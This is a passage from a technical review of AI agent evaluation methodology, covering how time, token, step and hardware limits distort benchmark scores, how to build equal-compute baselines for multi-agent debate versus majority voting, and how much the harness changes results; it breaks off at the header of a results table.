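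A limit can stop many trials but barely change the pass rate, because those trials would have failed anyway. On the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B had 5,760 seconds per trial, while Claude Code had 36,000. The shorter limit stopped 12 OpenCode trials over two runs. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode the longer limit, no trial timed out, but it passed only 32 of 89 trials, up from 31.

The context window gave a similar result. mini-SWE-agent does not shorten its conversation history, and with the same model 11 of its 45 trials overflowed the window. Another harness solved only three of those 11 tasks. Solving those three would have raised mini-SWE-agent's score by 6.7 points, compared with 24.4 points for solving all 11.

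Rerunning only the trials that hit a limit is a poor test of whether the limit mattered. Liu and Han reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, either after a response was cut off or without changing the repository. With the prompt that Claude Code uses to resume, OpenCode passed 63% on average, but it also passed 59% without the prompt, because fewer responses ran too long the second time. Raising the response cap from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens had a somewhat clearer effect. On 73 affected tasks with two trials each, passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 (p = 0.076), which suggests but does not establish that the cap caused OpenCode to fail some tasks.

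### Equal steps, unequal work

Liu and Han set a limit of 300 steps in all three harnesses. It counted model calls in the main conversation only, so calls by subagents did not use up the allowance. The amount of text the model processed in one step also differed. These are averages for the model GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
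| Steps per trial | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Input tokens per step | 75,000 | 46,000 | 35,000 |

A Claude Code step used about twice as much input as an OpenCode step. The number of steps a harness needs also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps, Claude Code 104 and OpenCode 88. A cap of 100 steps would therefore restrict mini-SWE-agent far more with DeepSeek than with GLM.

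Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 520 of their test cases in their own harness and in Claude Code, with the same step limits. They counted one model response as one step in Claude Code. The overall score was 39.5 in their harness and 34.6 in Claude Code. Claude Code scored 3.4 points higher on finding a camera's position and 22.9 points lower on animating a scene, although the animation task has only ten scenes. The two harnesses group image reading, edits and test renders into steps differently, so the same limit can allow different numbers and sequences of actions. Their prompts and context management also differed, and the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

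A step can also be much larger than a model call. In FML-bench, where Zou and colleagues gave six research agents 100 steps on each problem, a step is one run of the command that trains and validates a machine-learning model. Generating ideas, keeping notes and editing code do not count as steps. This choice suits a benchmark in which experiments use most of the resources, and the agents' total running times were similar, averaging 27 to 32 hours. But average token use ranged from 0.93 million for OpenEvolve to 2.29 million for the first version of The AI Scientist. The share of experiments that gave a valid result also differed, from about 89% for AIDE to 73% for The AI Scientist v2, so AIDE got about 16 more usable results from 100 steps.

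### How agents divide a budget into stages

The six agents also plan their 100 steps differently. The AI Scientist v2 gives 10 steps to a basic implementation, 20 to tuning its settings, 50 to creative research and 20 to ablations, which are experiments that remove or change parts of a method to see which ones matter. The first version of The AI Scientist lists its ideas at the start, then tests them one after another, with a maximum number of runs per idea. AIDE starts with several drafts, then improves the best one or, with a fixed probability, repairs a broken one. AIRA tries a set number of variations each time it returns to a promising solution. OpenEvolve has no stages, but it takes a fixed 70% of the earlier programs it modifies from an archive of the best ones, picks 20% at random, and picks 10% with weighting by score. Autoresearch doesn't divide its steps and tries to improve its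 current best solution until they run out.

A fixed division raises the question of what happens to steps that a stage does not use. Let bₖ be the allowance for stage k and nₖ the number of steps that the stage needs. There are three common possibilities:

- Unused steps expire. The agent completes its plan only if nₖ ≤ bₖ in every stage.
- Unused steps carry forward. The agent needs n₁ + … + nₖ ≤ b₁ + … + bₖ at the end of every stage.
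- All stages share one pool. Only the total has to fit.

Under the 10/20/50/20 division, suppose a problem's stages need 4, 12, 62 and 18 steps, 96 in all. If unused steps expire, the research stage stops 12 steps short, and the agent uses only 84 of its 100 steps. If unused steps carry forward, every stage can finish, because cumulative use is 4, 16, 78 and 96 steps against cumulative allowances of 10, 30, 80 and 100. Carrying forward does not help on a problem that needs 14, 10, 50 and 20 steps, because the first stage needs more than its allowance and has no earlier stage to draw from. A shared pool of 100 steps would cover all 94. Two agents with the same nominal 100 steps can therefore have different usable budgets, and readers cannot tell which rule applied if a report gives only the percentages for each stage.

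Zou and colleagues' AdaptiveSearch switches to broader exploration only once progress stalls, instead of using fixed stages. When progress on a problem stalls early, more steps remain for exploration.

### When another limit binds first

An evaluator may announce a limit on calls while a different limit decides the results. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, gave agents invented office tasks with accounting, email, file and calendar records. Their harness had four limits:

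- 1,024 output tokens per response
- 128,000 tokens per trial
- two tool calls more than the task requires
- two turns more than the number of allowed calls

In one experiment, the facts stayed the same but the agent had to follow a longer chain of records to reach them. Across 20 configurations, the success rate was 91.2% when the task required 2 calls, 87.5% for 6, 85.0% for 14 and zero for 30.

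The token budget stopped 69 of the 80 trials that required 30 calls, so this result may not reflect a limit on how long a chain the models can follow. The harness ended nine others because they had too few calls left to finish. None of the 80 got past 23 calls, so none came close to the limit of 32.

Tokens run out this suddenly because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the first prompt has s tokens and each step adds a tokens, then n steps use

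total input = n·s + a·n(n − 1)/2

With invented values of s = 2,000 and a = 400, 14 steps use about 64,000 tokens, or half the budget. The full budget covers 21 steps, and 30 steps would need 234,000 tokens. Doubling the length of a task more than doubles its token use, so a token budget that seems more than enough for medium tasks can make long ones impossible.

Xu and colleagues then had an ordinary program follow the chain and make the calls, and used the model only at the end. On a separate set of tasks, half of which required 30 calls, average token use fell from about 130,000 to 21,000 per trial, and success on the long tasks rose by 97 points. The long tasks therefore fit the token budget if the model doesn't have to reread the history at every call. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done with more tokens, because the program also removed chances for the models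 to make mistakes.

The cap on response length distorted another result. Xu and colleagues tested whether a longer list of tools makes agents worse. In six configurations, going from 8 to 128 visible tools lowered the success rate by 43.7 points. However, in 31% to 70% of the trials with the long list, the model hit the cap of 1,024 tokens, usually before it had made any call, and the harness counted the trial as a failure. With a cap sixteen times as high, the success rate fell by only 2.7 points. Testing only the lower cap would have suggested that these models are bad at choosing from many tools. The benchmark's automatic labels could lead to the same mistake, because they attribute 849 failures to tool selection even though the agent made no call in any of them and 838 had hit the response cap.

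Over the whole study, 91.5% of failed trials ended at a limit and only 5.5% with a wrong conclusion. Higher limits would not have prevented all of the failures at a limit. The 91.5% includes trials that the harness stopped because the agent had wasted too many calls to succeed, and without those the share is 78.7%. Some of the remaining trials would also have failed with more tokens, as OpenCode's did with more time.

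### Memory, processors and running time

A coding agent compiles programs, installs packages and runs tests, so its score also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) reports a 6-percentage-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the settings with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01). That difference is larger than many gaps between neighbouring systems on leaderboards.

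Anthropic compared six resource settings. Enforcing each task's specified resources exactly led to infrastructure errors in 5.8% of trials. With a ceiling of three times the specification, the rate fell to 2.1%, while the change in the score was within the noise (p = 0.40). According to ZenML's summary of the findings, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), resources up to three times the specification mainly prevent spurious failures, while larger amounts help agents solve tasks they could not solve before. For example, an agent with plenty of memory can load a whole dataset at once instead of writing code that processes it in pieces.

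Avoiding errors in 3.7% of trials could add at most 3.7 points, which is hard to detect on 89 tasks, so the p-value of 0.40 does not show that the score stayed the same up to the threefold ceiling. That ceiling is a reasonable setting for this benchmark, but Anthropic expects the right multiple to differ between benchmarks and asks evaluators to publish the multiple they use. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of each resource and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

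Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted this approach. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose settings that did not affect the final results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the output limit.

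Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the timeout or the cap on output tokens during its leaderboard run. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens, which they say might have helped. Sonnet 5's score therefore depends partly on a setting that mattered less for other models.

The new resource settings also mean that results from version 3.0 are not comparable with those from 4.0. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show whether old results still hold. The first number changes when there are new tasks or new resource limits, and evaluators then have to rerun the agents. If the second number changes, they have to regrade old trials, and if the third changes, the old results remain valid.

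### Cutting off finished trials

Generous limits show what a system can do when resources are not a constraint. Some users have less time or money, and evaluators can estimate performance at a lower budget from trials that they have already run. Let yᵢ be 1 if the system passed task i and 0 if not, and let tᵢ be the tokens it used. The estimated pass rate with a budget of b tokens is

S(b) = (1/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ · [tᵢ ≤ b]

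where the bracket is 1 if the trial stayed within the budget and 0 if it did not. Liu and Han applied this rule to one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in each of three harnesses. They set the budget at about 7,900 output tokens, the median over all trials. The numbers of passes with the budget are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
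| Median output tokens per trial | 6,400 | 7,300 | 9,900 |
| Passes without a budget, of 445 | 368 | 369 | 368 |
| Passes within the budget, of 445 | 238 | 219 | 150 |
| Pass rate without a budget, % | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Pass rate within the budget, % | 53.5 | 49.2 | 33.7 |

A three-way tie becomes a 20-point gap, and the harnesses rank from fewest tokens used to most. Since all three solved almost the same number of tasks, the new ranking depends only on the share of their successful trials that were short: 65% for Claude Code, 59% for OpenCode and 41% for mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han conclude that an equal budget, once it is small enough to limit the harnesses, measures how many tokens a harness uses.

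The main objection is that no agent in this experiment had a budget. An agent told it has 7,900 tokens may skip a last round of tests or submit an early fix. In the previous section's experiments, a running count of remaining calls helped a coding agent a great deal, but telling a small model its token cap did not help it. The size of the error is therefore hard to predict, and it may differ between harnesses, which would make even their ranking uncertain.

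The formula is also stricter than a real cap. It fails a trial that had the right fix after 5,000 tokens and spent another 4,000 checking it. A harness that stopped at 7,900 tokens and graded the repository would have passed that trial. Apart from random variation, the formula therefore gives a lower bound on what the same agents would achieve under an unannounced cap. A budget in money instead of output tokens might have left the three harnesses much closer together, because output tokens are only part of the cost and the average cost per trial on these tasks differed by only about 3% between them.

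### Scores across a range of budgets

Zhao and colleagues used a better retrospective method, grading the 3D scene as it stood at selected points in each trial, for nominal limits of 10 to 150 steps. Agents therefore got credit for work already done. From the 10-step limit to the 150-step limit, the overall score rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the model. Even the smallest gain exceeds the 11.6-point gap between the best and worst configurations in the main ranking. The order of the configurations also changed as the limit rose.

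The effect was concentrated in particular tasks. Scores for finding the camera's position rose by 51.3 points on average, with gains of 15.7 to 79.2 points for individual configurations. Scores for reproducing an object's movement changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points, probably in part because an untouched object already earns so much credit. The main ranking allowed 30 steps for the camera task, so a different limit could have changed the overall order.

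These curves have the same weakness as Liu and Han's calculation, because Zhao and colleagues did not rerun the agents under each limit. This matters less if agents don't know their limit, and the published prompts for the camera and furniture-placement tasks do not mention one. But an agent that knew it had ten steps might have made a quick guess at the camera's position before refining it.

Cutting a run short is more misleading when the agent plans around its step limit. In FML-bench, The AI Scientist v2 gained about 30% of its final validation improvement in the second half of its 100 steps, while AIDE gained 12% of its own. Cutting both off at step 50 would probably put AIDE ahead. At that point, The AI Scientist v2 is only 20 steps into its 50-step research stage. If it had been given 50 steps from the start, the same proportions would have produced stages of 5, 10, 25 and 10 steps,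 and it would have finished its plan.

The difference D between two systems' expected pass rates depends on the budget b, and a comparison with one cap estimates D at a single value of b. If the sign of D changes as b grows, each system is better at some budgets, and the evaluator's choice of cap determines which one the paper reports as better. In FML-bench, for example, The AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch were practically tied for first place after 100 steps. Zou and colleagues also averaged each agent's best validation score so far over all 100 steps, which rewards early progress, and this put Autoresearch first with 0.176, AIDE second with 0.161, and The AI Scientist v2 third with 0.158.

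Measuring a curve of scores against budgets doesn't have to cost much more than measuring a single score. The evaluator can run each system once with a generous limit, save its work at regular intervals, and grade each saved state. The evaluator can then rerun a few tasks with lower limits, tell the agents about those limits at the start, and compare the scores with the estimated curve. Tokens or money are usually better than steps for the horizontal axis, because different harnesses define a step differently.

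The points on such a curve come from the same trials, so they are not independent, and a lucky run raises several of them together. An evaluator who looks for the budget at which a favoured system has its largest lead is selecting on noise, as is a developer who reports the best of many variants. If a claim concerns one budget, the evaluator should choose that budget before seeing the curve.

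## Equal-compute baselines for multi-agent systems

Some harnesses run several agents on one task and let them exchange messages. In a debate, for example, each agent answers the question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and the harness takes a majority vote at the end. Developers often compare such a system with a single pass of one model. But five agents that each answer three times make 15 model calls, and extra calls can raise accuracy without any communication, as they did for the retry baselines on HumanEval. To learn whether communication helps, an evaluator needs a baseline that uses similar resources but doesn't let agents communicate.

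### Majority voting as a baseline

The usual equal-compute baseline for a multi-agent system is a majority vote over independent answers from one model. On a question with two options, a vote of five raises accuracy from 60% to 68% but lowers it from 40% to 32%, so voting helps only where the correct answer is already the model's most common one. Shared errors also limit the benefit. If every pair of K answers has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers would. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers reduce it as much as about 1.7 independent ones.

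In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and debate. They gave questions from seven sets to five copies of a small model, took a vote on the first answers, and then let the copies debate for two rounds and vote again. The table averages the accuracy of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

| Question sets | One pass, % | Vote on five first answers, % | Vote after debate, % |
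|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 67.0 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| Arithmetic | 77.3 | 94.0 | 79.0 |
| The other six | 65.3 | 71.4 | 70.3 |

Debate scored 4.5 points higher than one pass, but a vote on the copies' first answers, before any debate, scored 3 points higher still. Most of that 3-point gap comes from the arithmetic set. On the other six sets, the vote leads debate by only about a point, which is too little to show that debate does harm. Voting alone is enough to explain the gain over one pass, both on all seven sets and on the six without arithmetic.

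Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and adds one to that weight for every agent that gives the answer. An agent with a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time. If it then sees five answers from agents with the same beliefs, on average three are right and two are wrong. Its weights become 9 and 6, so its chance of being right is still 60%. In general, the expected belief in the correct answer never changes, which makes the belief a martingale.

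This conclusion depends on agents counting answers and ignoring the arguments for them. If correct arguments persuade agents more often than incorrect ones, debate can raise accuracy. The model still helps explain how debate can lose to a vote. When agents adopt each other's answers, their individual accuracy stays about the same, but their errors become more alike, so the final vote combines fewer independent opinions.

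### Six resources and a directional rule

Two systems can be equal in one resource and far apart in another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for evaluating multi-agent systems, asks researchers to record six resources for each system:

- thinking tokens, which the model generates as reasoning before its answer
- all input and output tokens
- money
- running time
- the number of independent samples
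- calls to outside tools and checkers, such as search engines and test suites

Researchers choose which of these to match before they see the results, and compare each one separately.

Resource use can rarely be matched exactly, so a gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of every matched resource. If a baseline used no more of any resource and scored at least as high, there is no gain over it. For example, if a debate uses as many tokens as 20 single samples and a vote of five samples matches its accuracy, the debate has no advantage. If the debate beats the five-sample vote, the result is undetermined, because a larger vote might have matched it. If the debate beats a vote of 20 or more samples, the gain over that vote counts, though a single agent could still do better by using the tokens in some other way.

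To find the number of samples that uses the same tokens, suppose that a prompt has c tokens and an answer has ℓ, so that one sample uses c + ℓ. K agents answering in T rounds make KT such calls. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others gave in the previous round. The total is KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens, and dividing by c + ℓ gives

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

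where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5,

k = 5·2 + 1·5·4·0.5 = 20

For instance, if prompts and answers have 400 tokens each, the ten calls use 8,000 tokens and reading the 20 answers from other agents uses another 8,000. The total of 16,000 is enough for 20 samples of 800 tokens. An evaluator who matched the number of agents would use a vote over five samples, and one who matched the number of calls would use a vote over ten.

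Choi and colleagues start counting debate rounds after the first answers, so their two-round debate has T = 3 in this formula. With r = 0.5, it would use as many tokens as 35 samples, seven times as many as the vote that beat it. If the agents reread the messages from every earlier round, it would use the equivalent of 52.5 samples.

Systems that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. In the two-round example, the debate uses 12,000 input tokens and generates 4,000, while the 20 samples use 8,000 input tokens and generate 8,000. If a generated token costs five times as much as an input token, about 13 samples cost as much as the debate.

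### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies had tested both a single pass and a baseline that combined several samples, which gave 318 paired comparisons. The multi-agent system did not beat the single pass in 195 of them. It did in the other 123, but in 53 of those (43%) it did not beat the sampled baseline.

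Only 15 of the 53 gains were initially larger than about two standard errors, so noise could explain many of the rest. Not all of the 70 remaining gains are evidence for coordination, because the sampled baselines often used fewer tokens. The rule excluded a gain in 356 of the 516 configurations, credited one against the baseline in 51, and left 109 undetermined. On average, multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points below sampled baselines and 1.2 points below baselines with a matched resource.

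The audit is not a fair sample of the literature. Six of the nine studies are sceptical re-examinations of multi-agent methods, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search protocol and states that the averages describe only this collection. Many comparisons share a baseline, so the result of 53 out of 123 does not come from 123 independent tests. One included study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, found the opposite pattern. Two multi-agent designs scored 70.0% and 71.4%, compared with 68.7% for a ten-sample vote that used roughly comparable computation.

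Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for debate's score minus voting's runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate could still have a small advantage that this experiment did not detect. A design in which a model reads several answers and writes a combined one scored 7.2 points lower than voting (interval 2.8 to 11.8).

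To test whether the content of the messages mattered, a placebo condition gave agents messages about other questions. These agents scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than agents in the real debate. Debate also made the agents agree on wrong answers more often. All five ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

### Equal thinking tokens

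Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set equal limits on thinking tokens instead of counting samples. They tested the systems without tools on FRAMES and the hardest questions from MuSiQue, which require four linked facts. A single agent received the whole budget in one call, while the multi-agent designs divided it among their members. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and another call combines the results. In the debate, two agents answer the question and criticise each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

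The table shows average accuracy over both benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent, % | Sequential, % | Debate, % | Ensemble, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
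| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the highest average. Its lead over the sequential design is well supported. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token budget, the single agent solved 124 questions that the sequential design missed, while the reverse happened on 72 (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). The single agent's lead over debate is less than a point at the two largest budgets, which is too small to rank them.

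Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is an exception to the averages: debate beat the single agent at every budget, by 3 to 10 points. At a budget of 5,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%, but debate used a reported 4,644 tokens and the single agent only 1,526. The result is therefore undetermined under the directional rule. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to list and weigh possible interpretations before answering, it scored 45.5% with 2,260 tokens, so much of the gap may come from how few thinking tokens the single agent used by default.

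The large multi-agent lead at 100 tokens is partly due to the sequential design exceeding its budget. On FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential design scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but the sequential design's reported usage was 281 thinking tokens, nearly three times its budget, compared with 84 for the single agent. With the two open-weight models, which stayed within 100 tokens, the sequential design's average lead was about 2 points instead of 7.

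Tran and Kiela found further problems with Gemini's token accounting. Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide, so a call can exceed it. With a budget of 10,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for the single agent but showed only about 359 tokens of reasoning. Visible reasoning also levelled off, at about 354 tokens with a budget of 1,000 and 359 with 10,000. Tran and Kiela call the reported counts inflated, but the counts could be correct if Google counts all the reasoning and displays only a summary. Either way, outside researchers cannot verify how much computation each Gemini system used, and Tran and Kiela matched only the budgets they requested.

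### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that pass between agents in a multi-agent system. The argument has four premises:

1. The single agent has access to all of C.
2. The messages M are computed from C, possibly with some randomness, and from nothing else.
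3. The multi-agent system bases its final answer only on M.
4. The single agent makes the best possible use of C.

The first two premises allow them to apply the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a text cannot add information about the answer. A summary, for example, cannot contain more evidence than the document it summarizes. Given the other two premises, the best answer based on C is right at least as often as the best answer based on M, because anyone who has C can generate the same messages from it and then apply whatever rule the multi-agent system uses.

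The theorem is not in dispute, so the argument is sound if its premises are true. Premise 3 is false for most debates, because the agents can reread the question as well as the messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version for this case, showing that if no agent has private evidence about the answer, the messages add no information to the context that all the agents share. This doesn't imply that the messages make the system worse.

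Premise 4 is a bigger problem. A model's own reasoning is also computed from its context, so the same inequality implies that thinking adds no information about the answer. Yet the single agent's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 42.6% as its thinking budget grew. Thinking helps because a model cannot use everything in its context at once, and messages from other agents might help for the same reason. The theorem does not include a token budget, so it cannot show whether it is better to use a given number of tokens on messages or on longer reasoning.

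Tran and Kiela accept that models use context imperfectly, and they tested what happens when the context gets worse. They damaged the input to Qwen3-30B in several ways and gave a single agent and a sequential multi-agent design 1,000 thinking tokens each. When they masked 30% of the input, the single agent scored 23.4% and the sequential design 22.1%. At 70%, the sequential design scored 23.1% and the single agent 22.0%. Both gaps are about one point, which is within noise for this number of questions. The sequential design had a clearer lead when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70% or added irrelevant sentences.

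Premise 2 fails when agents use tools to gather separate evidence. If one agent reads a company's filings and another reads news about a merger, their messages contain facts that a third agent has never seen. M is then not a function of that agent's context, and the inequality does not apply. A single agent with the same total tool-call budget could fetch both sources itself, which would restore the premise. Whether it would depends on its search strategy, its deadline and the size of its context window. Tran and Kiela's experiments cannot test this because their agents had no tools.

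### Six agentic benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did give their agents tools. They compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first design, agents worked independently and the harness joined their outputs without a vote. In the second, a coordinator assigned work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. The table gives average success rates for all but the fourth design. Three of the figures for independent agents are calculated from published relative changes.

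| Benchmark | Single agent, % | Independent, % | Coordinator, % | Debate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (20 tasks) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (20 tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 32.2 |
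| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Teams gained most on financial analysis, where a coordinator could assign regulatory news, company filings and business operations to different agents, and lost most on PlanCraft, where each action depends on the one before. In one PlanCraft example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although all of them could see the inventory. The differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are hard to interpret, because one task changes a model's score by 5 points and the 95% intervals typically extend about 20 points either way.

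Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum total number of iterations (roughly, steps), but their appendix gives different limits. The single agent could take 10 iterations, the debate 27 (three agents with three iterations in each of three rounds), and the coordinator's three agents up to 45, not counting the coordinator's own calls. Actual use also differed, averaging 7.2 turns for the single agent, 11.4 for independent agents, 26.1 for the debate and 27.7 for the coordinator design. They also report equal token use, but their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that the coordinator design used about three times as many tokens as the single agent.

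Under the directional rule, the PlanCraft losses therefore count against the teams, because the single agent did better with a smaller budget. The gain on Finance Agent is undetermined, because the single agent might have improved with 45 iterations or with several attempts. Independent agents, which exchanged no messages, achieved about 20 of the coordinator's 28 points of improvement, so most of the gain did not require communication. Without a baseline that combines several single-agent attempts with equal compute, it is unclear whether the remaining 8 points required it. The unequal limits also affect the audit of nine studies, which classified this study as matched on iterations and credited it with five gains.

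Kim and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. They call the effect robust because the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant (p = 0.004) in an analysis that accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. That coefficient is positive, which means that teams also do better on tasks where a single agent does well. The 45% claim depends on the interaction between that score and the number of agents, which has a p-value of 0.105 in the same analysis. Noise can also produce such a pattern, because a single agent that gets lucky has a high score, which leaves the team less room to improve on it.

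The web-research results looked better for teams with three newer models. The best team design scored 48% against a single agent's 45% with GPT-5.2, 50% against 36% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 48% against 34% with Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing the best of four designs on the same 100 tasks inflates these gains, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 14-point difference with each Gemini model.

### Latency, long contexts and divided evidence

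A team can justify using more tokens if it finishes sooner. If a task needs 12 searches of ten seconds each, a single agent searching one at a time takes two minutes. Three agents that split the searches evenly take 40 seconds, plus perhaps 20 to divide the work and combine the results. A fair comparison would then match running time rather than tokens. The single agent should also be free to run searches in parallel, and a vote can draw all its samples at once. Debate saves less time because each round has to wait for the previous one. Kim and colleagues discuss latency but did not measure it.

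Long tasks are another reason to divide the work. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses teams in which one agent has to read the others' reports. N reports of m tokens each fit in a context window of W tokens only if N·m ≤ W. With a window of 100,000 tokens and reports of 1,000 tokens, one coordinator can read 100 reports. A second layer of coordinators raises the limit to 10,000 reports. If windows were unlimited, a single coordinator that read everything would do at least as well as any hierarchy, by the same data-processing inequality.

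Each extra layer can also lose information. On a two-option question where every agent is slightly better than chance, a majority vote of three independent agents has 1.5 times one agent's margin over chance, so layers of such votes gradually strengthen a weak signal. But if more than one in six votes is passed on incorrectly, the margin shrinks at each layer and the final answer is close to a guess. If agents share errors, the tolerable rate is lower. Even a hierarchy that strengthens the signal beats a single agent with the same budget only if accuracy grows faster with more agents than with more computation for one agent. The theory has been tested only in simulations that share its assumptions, so it describes when a hierarchy could help but does not show that current agents meet those conditions.

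When evidence is divided among agents, their messages can add information that no single agent has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with an artificial choice between four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six further criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

| System (Llama 3.1 8B, 200 tasks) | Accuracy, % | Tokens per task |
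|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Debate with divided evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Vote of 30 calls with divided evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate with messages from other tasks | 24.8 | 34,819 |

Debate beat the vote by 17 points with nearly equal compute, but this is weak evidence that communication helped, because the agents did better when the messages were about other tasks. Random guessing would score 25%. The vote scored low because the shared evidence pointed to the wrong candidate, so anything that made agents change their minds raised the score. When an agent and all four of its peers had chosen the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that choice 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with irrelevant messages. Every agent mentioned all its private evidence in only 6% of the tasks.

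The right baseline for divided evidence depends on why the evidence is divided. If it fits in one context window and nothing prevents one agent from seeing all of it, the baseline should be the single call, which scored more than 70 points higher here with a thirtieth of the tokens. If privacy rules or separate databases keep the evidence apart, the fair comparison is a vote among agents with partial views, and irrelevant messages can help test whether the agents use what they are told. The failure may also come from how the harness shares information. In a small follow-up with DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, accuracy was 100% with all the evidence and zero with divided evidence. The agents had put 94% of their text into private reasoning that the others could not read.

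## How much the harness changes the score

Running several agents is one of many choices in harness design, and researchers disagree about how much these choices together affect the score. Zhang and colleagues, who want every agent score to come with a description of its harness, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. Liu and Han compared three widely used harnesses and found that switching harnesses usually changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. These findings differ mostly because the researchers compared different harnesses and models.

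### The case that the harness matters more

Zhang and colleagues argue from how the agent loop works. The harness assembles all of the model's input, so information from earlier steps, including errors, reaches the model only if the harness puts it there. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't correct one that never appears in its input. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that take many steps and to models of comparable ability.

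To test it, they compare two variances. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. Then

HV(M) = the variance of B(M, H) across harnesses, with the model fixed

MV(H) = the variance of B(M, H) across models, with the harness fixed

They predict that HV averaged over the models is often at least as large as MV averaged over the harnesses. They accept that a larger average MV in a grid of comparable models on long tasks would refute the claim.

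They ran such a grid on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per cell and a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries. The improved harness summarises older steps, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks the model's work, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Scores are in per cent and variances in squared percentage points.

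| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | HV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
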